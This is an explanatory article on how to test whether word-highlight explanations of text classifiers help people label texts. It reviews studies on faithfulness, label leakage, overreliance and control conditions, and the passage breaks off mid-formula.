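# Do highlighted words help people make better decisions? How to test it, and what the experiments found

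## What highlighted explanations are and how they might help

A highlighted explanation is a text in which colour marks the words that counted most towards a model's decision. Developers put such highlights into tools for people who label texts or check a model's answers. The film review below has six words, and three of them carry a highlight:

> I **really loved** this **amazing** film

The review is a demonstration text from *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a page in the manual for shapiq, a software library that scores words. The model behind the highlights is a version of DistilBERT, a compact language model, that was trained on reviews from the film website IMDb. It is a text classifier, meaning it takes a text and returns a score for a label, here positive or negative. The program first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a long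 list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then combine the embeddings into one score. Training adjusts that arithmetic until the scores fit a large set of reviews with known labels.

The score comes without reasons. A feature attribution method supplies one number per word for that word's influence on the output, and for this review the numbers are:

| I | really | loved | this | amazing | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
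| 0.043 | 0.137 | 0.147 | −0.019 | 0.156 | 0.008 |

They add up to 0.472, the model's score for the whole review, on a scale where the same review with every word masked scores zero.

### How the words get their scores

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), scores words by testing how the classifier responds when some of them are deleted. It makes many copies of the review and removes a random set of words from each, leaving fragments such as "I loved film" or "really this amazing". It runs the classifier on every fragment, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the words present. Fragments closer to the full review count more in the fit. The linear model's weights become the word scores, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with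 any classifier.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Start with every word masked, restore the words one at a time, and note how far the score moves when "amazing" comes back. The movement depends on which words are already visible, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. For word *i* in a text of *n* words:

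$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *f(S)* is the classifier's score with only the words in *S* visible, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word *i*. Six words have 64 subsets, and shapiq estimated the scores in the table using at most 50 runs. Each additional word doubles the number of subsets, so the program has to sample them for a review of ordinary length. SHAP scores plus a fixed starting value add up to the model's output. LIME scores don't have to, although Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces SHAP scores with the right weighting.

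Gradient methods use the model's internals to measure how much the output would change if a word's embedding changed slightly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish this sensitivity from the word's actual contribution. A model may be very sensitive at the position of "this" because a different word there would change the verdict, even though "this" itself contributed almost nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives an estimate of the contribution. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates the gradient along a straight path from an empty input, such as an all-zero embedding, to the real one. This helps with well-trained models, whose gradient at the real input can be close to zero even for words that matter.

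Many language models use attention weights, which are never negative, to set how much of each token's information flows into the next step. Since the model already computes these weights, using them as highlights takes little extra computation. But they are a doubtful guide to which words mattered, because the model applies them to representations that already include information from neighbouring words. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) manipulated the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Other researchers replied that such results do not rule attention out in every case, while Bastings and Filippova argue that there are better tools for finding which words mattered.

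People can also mark the words. A human rationale for the sample review would probably cover "loved" and "amazing", but how much people mark depends heavily on their instructions. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had crowd workers mark short film reviews. When told to mark words whose removal would lower their confidence, workers marked 21% of the text. When shown examples with whole phrases marked, they marked 45%. The workers knew the correct label beforehand, so their rationales give reasons for that label and carry no information about any model.

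These methods are still in use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists the same families and notes recent adaptations to models that generate text.

### From scores to colours

Colour conventions differ between tools. In SHAP's text plot, red words raise the model's output and blue words lower it. In a medical illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, green marks the symptoms that support a diagnosis and red marks the evidence against it. A labeller who switches between these displays may therefore misinterpret red.

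Some displays drop the sign of the scores. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, wanted to compare LIME and SHAP with attention, so they used shades of blue and set all negative scores to zero. The six-word review loses almost nothing this way, since only "this" has a negative score. Mixed reviews lose far more. The SHAP manual scores a review of a Mel Brooks film in which "lovable" gets +2.385 and "Many of the jokes fall flat" gets −0.775. Its positive scores total about 12.2 and its negative ones about 6.3, so a display without negative scores would hide every passage that counted against the verdict. Colouring words only by the size of the score is no better, because praise and complaint then look the same.

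Keeping only the top few words is also common. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a study that showed people the top five. In the sample review, the top three words account for 93% of the total score, so leaving out the rest loses little. But a short list can also omit important context. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, includes a customer's review of a kitchen utensil. LIME's top three words for the positive label were "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps", but the customer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably" and the product was "not what I wanted".

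A longer list would not fully fix this, because one score per word cannot show that two words worked together, a limit that Sun also stresses. In the sample review, "really" is not praise by itself, and its score of 0.137 presumably depends on the "loved" that follows.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation's faithfulness must be kept separate from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people.

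Suppose the classifier had learned that reviews with the word "film" tend to be more positive than reviews with "movie", and relied on little else. Highlighting "film" would then be faithful, though most readers would find it absurd, and highlighting "loved" and "amazing" would look right but misdescribe the model. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real classifier like this. It distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and LIME traced one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

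*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives an example of the opposite case, a highlight that is plausible but may not be faithful. A model of an older type than DistilBERT rated a film review as clearly negative, with an output of 0.01, and its attention fell on "waste", as in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights so that they fell on "was" instead, and the output stayed the same. Most readers would accept the first highlight and reject the second, but the prediction is the same with both, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

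Researchers usually test faithfulness without human judges, by deleting the high-scoring words and measuring how much the output changes. This is reasonable, because a person who could judge faithfulness by eye would not need the explanation. But deleting words leaves a text unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova point out that the output may change for that reason alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that when the scores determine how much text the test keeps, a method that gives higher scores overall can do better simply because more of the text remains.

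### Three jobs for participants

Experiments ask participants to do one of three tasks, and success at one is not evidence of success at another. Participants may try to label the text correctly, which for the sample review means deciding whether its writer liked the film. They may guess what the model will say, whether or not that answer is correct. Or they may rate the explanation, for instance for how helpful or convincing it is.

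Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had people test the same nine scoring methods on the first two jobs, using product reviews and scientific abstracts. Scores ran from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right). When people saw only the top three words and guessed the model's prediction, LIME scored about 0.7. When they had to find the correct label for texts on which the model was unsure, LIME scored 0.02 and −0.02, no better than words picked at random. Participants did not see the full text in either task, which makes both harder than ordinary labelling, but the gap between the results is very large.

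Ratings can mislead as well. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether a plate of food exceeded a given share of fat, with advice from a simulated AI. One explanation showed similar plates and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who only had to guess the AI's answer were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and trusted the similar plates more. People who had to decide for themselves trusted the ingredient lists more, yet when the AI was wrong they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar plates. The study used photographs and no highlighted words, so it is more relevant to how to test explanations than to highlights themselves.

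For the same reason, a low rating does not show that highlights harm decisions. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) often criticised word highlighting in a detector of fake reviews, because nothing connected the highlighted words to the verdict. Their criticism does not show how well they would have spotted fake reviews with and without the highlighting.

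Better labelling also doesn't prove that highlights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model worked.

### Four effects

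A claim that highlights "helped" may refer to any of four effects: people became more accurate, became faster, agreed with the model more often, or said they trusted it more. The last two are easy to confuse with each other and with accuracy. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and warn that agreement alone does not show whether people followed good or bad advice.

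Highlights can make people agree with a model more often without making their decisions more accurate. In an invented example, a model labels 100 reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. Without highlights, a labeller accepts 70 of the 80 correct answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With highlights, the same labeller accepts 78 of the correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Agreement rises from 80% to 96%, but the labeller's accuracy stays at 80% because the eight extra correct answers are offset by eight extra mistakes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experimental work in which explanations increased reliance without improving the joint decisions of people and AI.

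The same caution applies to speed. A labeller who reads only the highlighted words "really", "loved" and "amazing" will label the sample review quickly and correctly, but will mislabel any review whose meaning depends on a word that isn't highlighted.

### Catching mistakes or persuading

Highlights are meant to help people catch a model's mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that people usually know something about the subject and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it. In one of their tests, 27 graduate students judged an image classifier that called any animal on snow a wolf. Ten trusted it at first, and three still did after seeing which parts of the images it had used. This is evidence that explanations can help people spot a bad model. But the researchers had built the classifier to be bad, and the students had all taken a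 course in machine learning. The students also judged the model as a whole, while a labeller has to judge one answer at a time, often from a model that is usually right.

Highlights may instead only persuade people to agree with the model. Salesforce's *SHAP for sentiment analysis* includes the review "What a great movie! if you have no taste." and lists it under the positive class. If "great" were highlighted, an attentive labeller might notice that the highlight leaves out the sarcastic ending and overrule the model, but a hurried one would see a word of praise beside a positive label and accept it.

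Which of these happens depends largely on whether highlights look different when the model is wrong, and early evidence suggests they often do not. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image model that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one because of its fretboard, and they remark that such an explanation increases trust even though the answer is wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's results for text are similar. For high-confidence predictions, LIME's three words led people to the model's answer with a score of about 0.75 when that answer was correct and 0.64 when it was wrong. Those participants could not see the rest of the text, where a labeller might still find evidence against the highlight.

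## Choosing what each group of labellers sees

Highlights that help people catch mistakes and highlights that merely persuade can produce the same rise in accuracy. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to give different groups different screens. Six screens cover most of what a test needs:

- the text alone (the unaided condition)
- the text with highlights
- the text with the model's answer
- the text with the answer and the model's confidence in it, such as "positive, 92%"
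- the text with the answer and highlights
- the text with the answer and random highlights, which fall on words picked by chance

Few studies can pay for all six. The choice depends on the question, because each pair of groups answers a different one.

| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Text alone / text with highlights | Whether highlights help people read, provided they don't reveal the model's answer |
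| Text alone / answer | What the model's answer is worth without any explanation |
| Answer / answer with highlights | What highlights add, including the effect of having any extra marks on the screen |
| Answer / answer with random highlights | The effect of the extra marks alone |
| Answer with random highlights / answer with real highlights | Whether it matters which words carry the colour |
| Answer with confidence / answer with highlights | Whether highlights do better than a single number |
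| Text with highlights / answer with highlights | What the answer adds once people have highlights |

If one group sees only the text and another sees the text with the AI's answer and highlights, any gain could come entirely from the answer. Buçinca and colleagues avoided this problem in their food study by giving one group no AI, another only recommendations, and a third both recommendations and explanations.

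In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues recommend showing the model's confidence alongside its answer, as a stronger baseline than the answer alone. A confidence score is easy to display and is meant to help people decide which answers to doubt. It can only do that if the model is right more often when its confidence is high, so a tester should check this before recruiting anyone. In their study of legal contracts, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues calibrated the model's confidence and still found no correlation between it and the accuracy of the predictions.

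### A worked design: fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) reports an experiment that included most of these groups. Participants read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or deceptive. The experiment used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half by crowd workers who were asked to make up a stay. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, on 80% of the reviews. It classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

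The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker practised on three reviews, passed an attention check and then labelled 20 reviews. Each group of 80 workers made 1,600 decisions, five for each test review, so every group judged the same reviews. The model's accuracy on those reviews was 87%.

The highlights covered the ten words with the largest weights in each review. One version used a single colour and another, the heatmap, used darker blue for larger weights. Neither showed whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because Lai and Tan did not want the colours to reveal the predicted label.

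| What workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review alone | 51.1% |
| Review and predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Unaided workers did no better than chance. Highlights without the label produced a small but statistically significant gain, both as a heatmap and in a single colour, and the heatmap was not significantly better than the single colour. Lai and Tan suspect that there might have been no gain without the practice reviews. One of these was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my", and a worker later described looking for reviews with the most "my"s and "I"s.

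Adding the heatmap to the label raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but this is not clear evidence for highlights, because adding the statement about the model's accuracy instead produced at least as large a gain. That statement was identical for every review, so it could not have helped anyone work out which of the model's answers were wrong. Even when Lai and Tan falsely told another group that the model was 50% accurate, that group did significantly better than workers who saw the label with no figure. The advantage disappeared only when they added that the model was right "5 out of 10 times".

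### Random highlights as a control

Lai and Tan also showed one group the label with a heatmap on randomly chosen words, as many as in the real heatmap. These workers agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than workers who saw only the label. Agreement was 78.7% with the real heatmap. Without the random group, a reader would have credited the whole increase over the label alone to the model's choice of words.

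The difference between 73.4% and 78.7% was statistically significant, and Lai and Tan conclude that the real highlights had an effect beyond placebo. That is fair, but the effect may have been persuasion, since real highlights on "my" and "Chicago" could make a verdict more convincing whether or not it is correct.

A stricter control would match the kind of words highlighted as well as the number. Randomly chosen words will often include ones like "the" and "of", and people may dismiss these highlights as a software fault. The same control is also useful when the model's answer is hidden, since any highlighting might make people read more carefully or skip more of the text.

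### How much of the gain is only agreement

When there are just two possible labels, simple arithmetic shows how much of a gain required better judgement. A labeller who accepts a right answer is right. A labeller who rejects a wrong answer is also right, because only the correct label remains. If *a* is the model's accuracy, it follows that

$$\text{accuracy} = a \times g_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \times (1-g_{\text{wrong}})$$

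where *g*<sub>right</sub> is the share of the model's right answers that people accept and *g*<sub>wrong</sub> is the share of its wrong answers that they accept.

Now suppose people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and accept both equally often. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove that their expected accuracy then rises in a straight line with agreement for any model that beats chance. With Lai and Tan's figures for the label and heatmap, it is

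$$0.87 \times 0.787 + 0.13 \times 0.213 = 0.712$$

The group actually scored 72.5%, which is 1.3 points more than indiscriminate agreement would have produced. The group that saw only the label scored 61.9%, so about 9 of the 10.6 points that the heatmap added required no better judgement of individual reviews. The heatmap's contribution to judgement was at most 1.3 points, because workers in every group, including those without highlights, agreed somewhat more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

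With overall agreement written as *A*, the identity can be rearranged to separate the two effects:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,A + 2a(1-a)\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}})$$

Only the last term depends on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. For a model with 87% accuracy, ten more points of agreement add 7.4 points of accuracy, while widening the gap between *g*<sub>right</sub> and *g*<sub>wrong</sub> by ten points adds 2.3. In a study with such a model, accuracy will therefore depend far more on persuasion than on judgement.

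The rearranged form also gives a minimum accuracy for the group that saw random highlights. With 73.4% agreement and no discernment, the group would have been 67.3% accurate. It did have some discernment, so its accuracy was higher. Colouring random words therefore produced at least half of the improvement that the real heatmap did.

Schoeffer and colleagues give equations for calculating how often people accept a model's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. The equations use three published numbers: the model's accuracy, people's agreement with the model and people's accuracy. For the real heatmap, the equations show that workers accepted about 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. Workers overruled the model in 21% of decisions and were correct in only about one in six of those.

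Someone who scores 51% alone should accept nearly every answer from a model that scores 87%, and the heatmap moved people in that direction. But a sentence about the model's accuracy had the same effect, and these results give little reason to think the heatmap would protect people from a worse model. The identity holds exactly only when there are two labels, because with three or more a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

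### When highlights give away the answer

The group that sees highlights without an answer is informative only if the highlights don't reveal the answer. When they do, the problem is called label leakage, and the clearest case comes from the same hotel reviews. In one experiment from *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) gave 480 workers a tutorial and then split them into six groups. Workers who saw the ten most important words highlighted in blue did no better than workers who saw no highlights (p = 0.67). With the same kind of highlights in two colours, red for words associated with deceptive reviews and green for words associated with genuine ones, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the predicted label to the two colours made no further significant difference.

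Lai and colleagues consider this good news, because people did well with a fairly weak form of help and kept more control over the decision. But the colours may have revealed the model's label. In a review from their tutorial that the model had called deceptive, seven words were red ("chicago", "my" and "will" among them) and three were green. Workers can usually work out the label by counting the colours, which would explain why showing it as well added so little. This isn't proof, since the colours also carry information about each word, but a group with two-colour highlights is better treated as an answer-shown condition.

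Leakage can also distort comparisons between methods. In another experiment, the same researchers used BERT, a neural language model, and found that people labelled more accurately with highlights from LIME than with those from attention weights. LIME's highlights were red and green, while the attention highlights had only one colour, so the colour scheme could explain part of LIME's advantage.

Even with only one colour, the choice of highlighted words can reveal the answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that LIME, SHAP and common gradient methods score words for one label, so the top words tend to support that label and leave the evidence against it unmarked. They describe a hospital note that reads "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" means patient). The full note might suggest a 55% chance of readmission, but if the highlights leave out "denies", the chance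 could look like 80%.

The highlights in that example were made for the true label. A test must never do this, because it shows participants the correct answer. Highlights made for the predicted label reveal the model's prediction instead, and can make it look more certain than it is. Lai and Tan's single-colour highlights should reveal less about the prediction, since they mark the words with the largest weights, whichever label those words support. As a more general remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose preferring words that preserve the model's probabilities for all labels, including any uncertainty.

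A pilot can measure how often highlights leak the model's label. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a reader can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. Its readers were language models, but a few people could instead guess the model's label from only the highlighted words. The experimenter then splits the texts by whether the guess was right, calculates the effect of highlights in each set, and averages the two effects. If highlights help only where they leak, they probably help by revealing the model's answer.

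Leakage is a real risk when the task is to guess the model's prediction. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that, when language models replaced participants and the label names were hidden, an "explanation" consisting only of the predicted class beat every genuine method. Some leakage is unavoidable, though, because words that are good evidence for a label also suggest it, and a labeller may be right to follow them.

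### Different people or the same people

Each person sees one version of the screen in a between-subject design and several in a within-subject design. Lai and Tan used a between-subject design and let each worker take part only once. Lai and colleagues did the same because workers can't unlearn a tutorial. They can't unlearn highlights either. A worker who has learned from highlights that "my" is suspicious will look for it in the next review without highlights, which makes the condition without highlights look better than it is.

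A within-subject design compares people with themselves, so differences in skill matter less and the study needs fewer participants (the section on sample size covers how many). *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a between-subject and a within-subject experiment on people who believed an AI was helping them. The between-subject experiment kept experience with one system from affecting judgements of the other, and the within-subject experiment gave more statistical power.

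A study can combine the two. The food study had different people in each of its three groups, but everyone in the group with explanations saw one type for half of the study and the other type for the other half. Showing each person both types suits a comparison of two highlighting methods, as long as half of the participants start with each method, because carry-over does less damage there than in a comparison between highlights and no highlights.

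Some experiments make the comparison within a single decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a staged design to separate the effect of the model's prediction from that of its explanation. In the contract study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, participants could reveal the model's answer and confidence before making a first decision. Those in the highlight condition then saw the highlights and decided again. The experimenter can see which decisions changed after the highlights appeared and whether each change was an improvement.

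Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people asked for a first decision may stick to it, and that in many real workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before the model's answer appears. As a compromise, participants in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) completed every case alone before going through the same cases again, in random order, with AI support. People may still improve just because they are reading a text for the second time. A group that reads everything twice without help would show how large that improvement is.

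### Practice and pay

Practice needs as much planning as the main task because it can change the result. Lai and Tan's workers practised on the same screen they would use later, so the difference between groups includes whatever the highlight groups learned from highlights during practice. Lai and colleagues measured the effect of training by giving some workers highlights with a tutorial and others highlights without one. The tutorial raised accuracy for all three highlighting methods. Testing highlights without explaining them may therefore underestimate how much they can help trained staff.

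The instructions also need testing. In a pilot with 16 students, Lai and colleagues found that some thought a computer had written the deceptive reviews. They added a question about this to the main experiments and excluded workers who failed the attention checks.

Pay affects how hard people try and what they try to do. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. Researchers offered a base fee plus a bonus in 47 of them, and most of the others mentioned only a flat fee. A flat fee tempts workers to accept every answer the AI gives and finish quickly.

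A bonus for accuracy is an improvement, but it can also reward people for copying the model's answer when that answer is on the screen. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that the usual bonus rewards a correct final decision whether people worked it out or copied it. Lai and Tan paid 5 cents per review plus a bonus of 2 cents for each correct label. Over 20 reviews, a worker who accepted every answer without thinking could expect a bonus of about 35 cents, compared with an average of 29 cents for workers with the label and heatmap and 20 cents for unaided workers. *When Thinking Pays Off* tries to fix this with two bonus levels that depend on the model's confidence, while keeping overall pay equal between conditions. Every group should have the same bonus scheme, or the effect of a difference in pay could be mistaken for an effect of highlights.

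### The model's accuracy relative to people's

The hotel study could show that highlights make people follow a model that is much better at the task than they are. It was much less able to show whether highlights help people correct a model, because the workers had little basis for correcting it.

In a two-label task, people who overrule the model either correct an error or introduce one, so they beat the model only if they are right in more than half of those cases. Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that beating a model of accuracy *a* requires agreeing with it more than 2*a* − 1 of the time, which is 74% here. Lai and Tan's random-highlight group agreed 73.4% of the time, so it could not have beaten the model even if it had chosen perfectly which answers to overrule.

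Clinical data fit this picture. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then decided again. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the accuracy of the final decisions fell between the two. For knee scans, radiologists scored 76% alone, the AI 80% and the radiologists with AI 77%. In the other three studies, the clinicians were slightly or clearly more accurate than the AI, and their final decisions were more accurate than either. For bowel endoscopy, clinicians scored 77% alone, the AI 73% and the clinicians with AI 80%. Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Their analysis compares different tasks, not different levels of AI accuracy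 on the same task, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed to the results. It also did not test highlights.

A task can also be too easy for people. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues give the example of laptop reviews averaging 15 words, which people label correctly and confidently without help. They examined 53 datasets used in research on explanations and judged only 17 suitable for studying whether people rely on a model appropriately. Suitability also changes as models improve. On one contract dataset, their model scored 24.5 points above the earlier published result for recognising supported and contradicted claims, which made the task worth studying. If models improve until they rarely need correcting, the task can become unsuitable again.

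An experimenter who has only a very accurate model can still choose cases so that participants see more of its mistakes. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition* did this instead of training a weaker model, because a weaker model's errors and explanations would not resemble those of a system anyone would deploy. Participants then see mistakes more often than they would at work, which may make them more suspicious of the model.

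Suppose highlights widen the gap between how often labellers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones by 20 points, without changing how often they agree with the model overall. By the rearranged identity, labellers' accuracy rises by 8.4 points if the model is right 70% of the time, but by only 1.9 points if it is right 95% of the time. A study of ordinary size could easily miss the smaller gain. A test of whether highlights help people catch errors therefore needs a model about as accurate as the people using it, and several later experiments were designed that way.

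## Measuring accuracy, speed and trust

The experimenter has to decide what to record, and the main result in favour of highlights shows how much depends on that choice. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) found that crowd workers labelled texts faster and more accurately when three words in each text were highlighted in yellow. They reported that productivity more than doubled, and warned that one kind of highlight made workers trust the model too much. The gains in accuracy and speed are clear in their data, but the doubling and the excess trust come from formulas that need closer examination.

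### Three yellow words

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either sorted books into nine categories by their product descriptions or judged whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. The 1,024 reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters long, with equal numbers for each star rating from one to four and from seven to ten. The model for each task was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that ignores word order, and classified about 86% of books and 87% of reviews correctly. Workers did not see the model or its predictions.

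Nine different workers labelled each text. For every label, the software chose at random between the plain text, the text with three LIME highlights and the text with three highlights from a covariance method. The covariance method finds words that tend to occur in texts for which the model predicts a given class *k*:

$$\mathbf{a}_k = \mathbf{X}^\top \hat{\mathbf{y}}_k$$

Each row of **X** holds the word values of one test text, **ŷ**<sub>k</sub> holds the model's predictions for class k, and **a**<sub>k</sub> holds the resulting score for each word. To choose highlights for a review, Schmidt and Biessmann took the class the model predicted as most likely, multiplied each word's score by its value in that review, and coloured the top three words.

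| Task | Highlights | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | None | 61.67% | 8.67 s |
| Books | LIME | 64.50% | 8.10 s |
| Books | Covariance | 65.87% | 8.12 s |
| Reviews | None | 78.01% | 8.91 s |
| Reviews | LIME | 81.72% | 7.18 s |
| Reviews | Covariance | 84.52% | 6.66 s |

The differences in accuracy and time were statistically significant in both tasks (p < 0.01), but the accuracy test treats labels as independent, even though one worker could supply many of them. Workers could also see plain and highlighted texts in the same session, so carry-over may have made the gain from highlighting look smaller than it was.

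Accuracy varied across book categories and between positive and negative reviews, which an average doesn't show. Covariance highlights raised accuracy from 39.87% to 54.90% in one book category, while LIME lowered it from 85.33% to 83.75% in another. With covariance highlights, workers recognised 92.43% of positive reviews but only 76.77% of negative ones. A tester who cares more about one kind of mistake, such as missing a complaint, should report accuracy for each label separately.

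### Accuracy against a doubtful gold label

A gold label is the label that the experimenter treats as correct. For IMDb, it comes from the reviewer's star rating, with fewer than five stars counting as negative and more than six as positive. Workers see only the text of the review. If a reviewer praises the cast for three paragraphs and then gives the film four stars, a worker who reasonably answers "positive" is marked wrong.

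Some IMDb labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the test set and had crowd workers check them. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) describes the number of errors they found as non-negligible. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that agreement among the workers was not much better than chance, at 0.131 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second check of the flagged reviews, under a new protocol, raised agreement to 0.464.

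Random errors in the gold labels make highlights look less useful than they are. In a two-label task with a share *e* of wrong gold labels,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = e + (1-2e) \times \text{true accuracy}$$

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect labeller scores 95% and a true gain of 6.5 points shrinks to about 5.9. Errors are more dangerous when the model has learned them from its training labels. If the test labels contain the same kind of mistake, highlights can lead workers to the wrong label, and their measured accuracy will rise.

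Label noise also affects which of the model's answers count as wrong. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, had people predict what share of raters would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing among four ranges. They picked comments so that their neural network was right on half of them by the original labels. Those labels came from as few as ten raters each, and the researchers worried that selecting so many apparent model errors would also select many badly labeled comments, so they had 54 new people rate every comment. The model was right on only 37.5% of the comments under the new labels. Any measure of overreliance based on the original labels would have misclassified many of the model's answers.

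New labels should come from people who see no highlights, preferably from the same population as the participants. It is easier to keep only clear cases. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used 50 unambiguous texts for each of its beer and book review tasks. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, but it removes the borderline texts, where a labeller might most want help.

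### Decision time

Recorded times can include interruptions as well as work on the task. Schmidt and Biessmann hid each text until the worker clicked a start button, which excluded delays before the click, but a worwho answers the phone after clicking still records a very long time. If nine workers take 8 seconds each and a tenth takes three minutes, the mean is about 25 seconds and the median is 8. For this reason, Schmidt and Biessmann used a significance test that compares the ranks of the times, although they published mean times. A tester should publish medians as well, or analyse the logarithm of the times, which reduces the effect of extreme values.

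Very fast workers are a problem too. Bansal and colleagues removed participants whose median time was under 2 seconds per review and those who gave every review the same label. Researchers need to fix such rules in advance and report the number of exclusions for each group. If highlights lead people to click through without reading, a speed rule will remove more people from the highlight group and hide the harm the experiment should detect.

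Attention checks catch careless workers but can distort measurements of speed. Carton and colleagues left them out of their main experiment because workers who expect a trap in the text have to read every word, which could cancel any time that highlights save. They relied instead on a bonus for correct answers, then repeated the analysis without the 22 of 480 participants whose accuracy was unusually low. The apparent slowdown from showing the model's prediction was no longer significant (p rose from 0.045 to 0.067), but the time saved by adding highlights to the prediction still was.

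Response times can also show how people did the task. A review of 400 characters has about 70 words, which most adults need at least 15 seconds to read properly. In Schmidt and Biessmann's 2019 study, unaided workers took 9 seconds on average, though many of the reviews were much longer than 400 characters. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent around 17 seconds per review, and in pilots of the same tasks unaided people were right 85% to 87% of the time. The texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but Schmidt and Biessmann's workers were almost certainly skimming. Their gains may not carry over to staff who read every text in full.

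Measurements of speed should also include the time it takes to compute the highlights. LIME took 0.75 seconds per text on a 2017 laptop, and the covariance method took 0.014 seconds. If workers had to wait while LIME ran, they would lose over 40% of the 1.73 seconds it saved them on each review.

### How accuracy and speed became a doubling of productivity

Schmidt and Biessmann combined accuracy and speed in an information transfer rate, measured in bits per second:

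$$\text{ITR} = \frac{I(H;Z)}{t}, \qquad I(H;Z) = \sum_{h,z} p(h,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h,z)}{p(h)\,p(z)}$$

*H* stands for the workers' labels, *Z* for either the true labels or the model's predictions, and *t* for the mean decision time. The mutual information *I* is how much knowing a worker's label reduces uncertainty about *Z*. It is zero if the worker guesses at random, and one bit if the worker is always right and there are two equally common labels.

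The review task is close to a standard case in information theory, a balanced two-way channel that gets each bit right with probability *p*. For such a channel,

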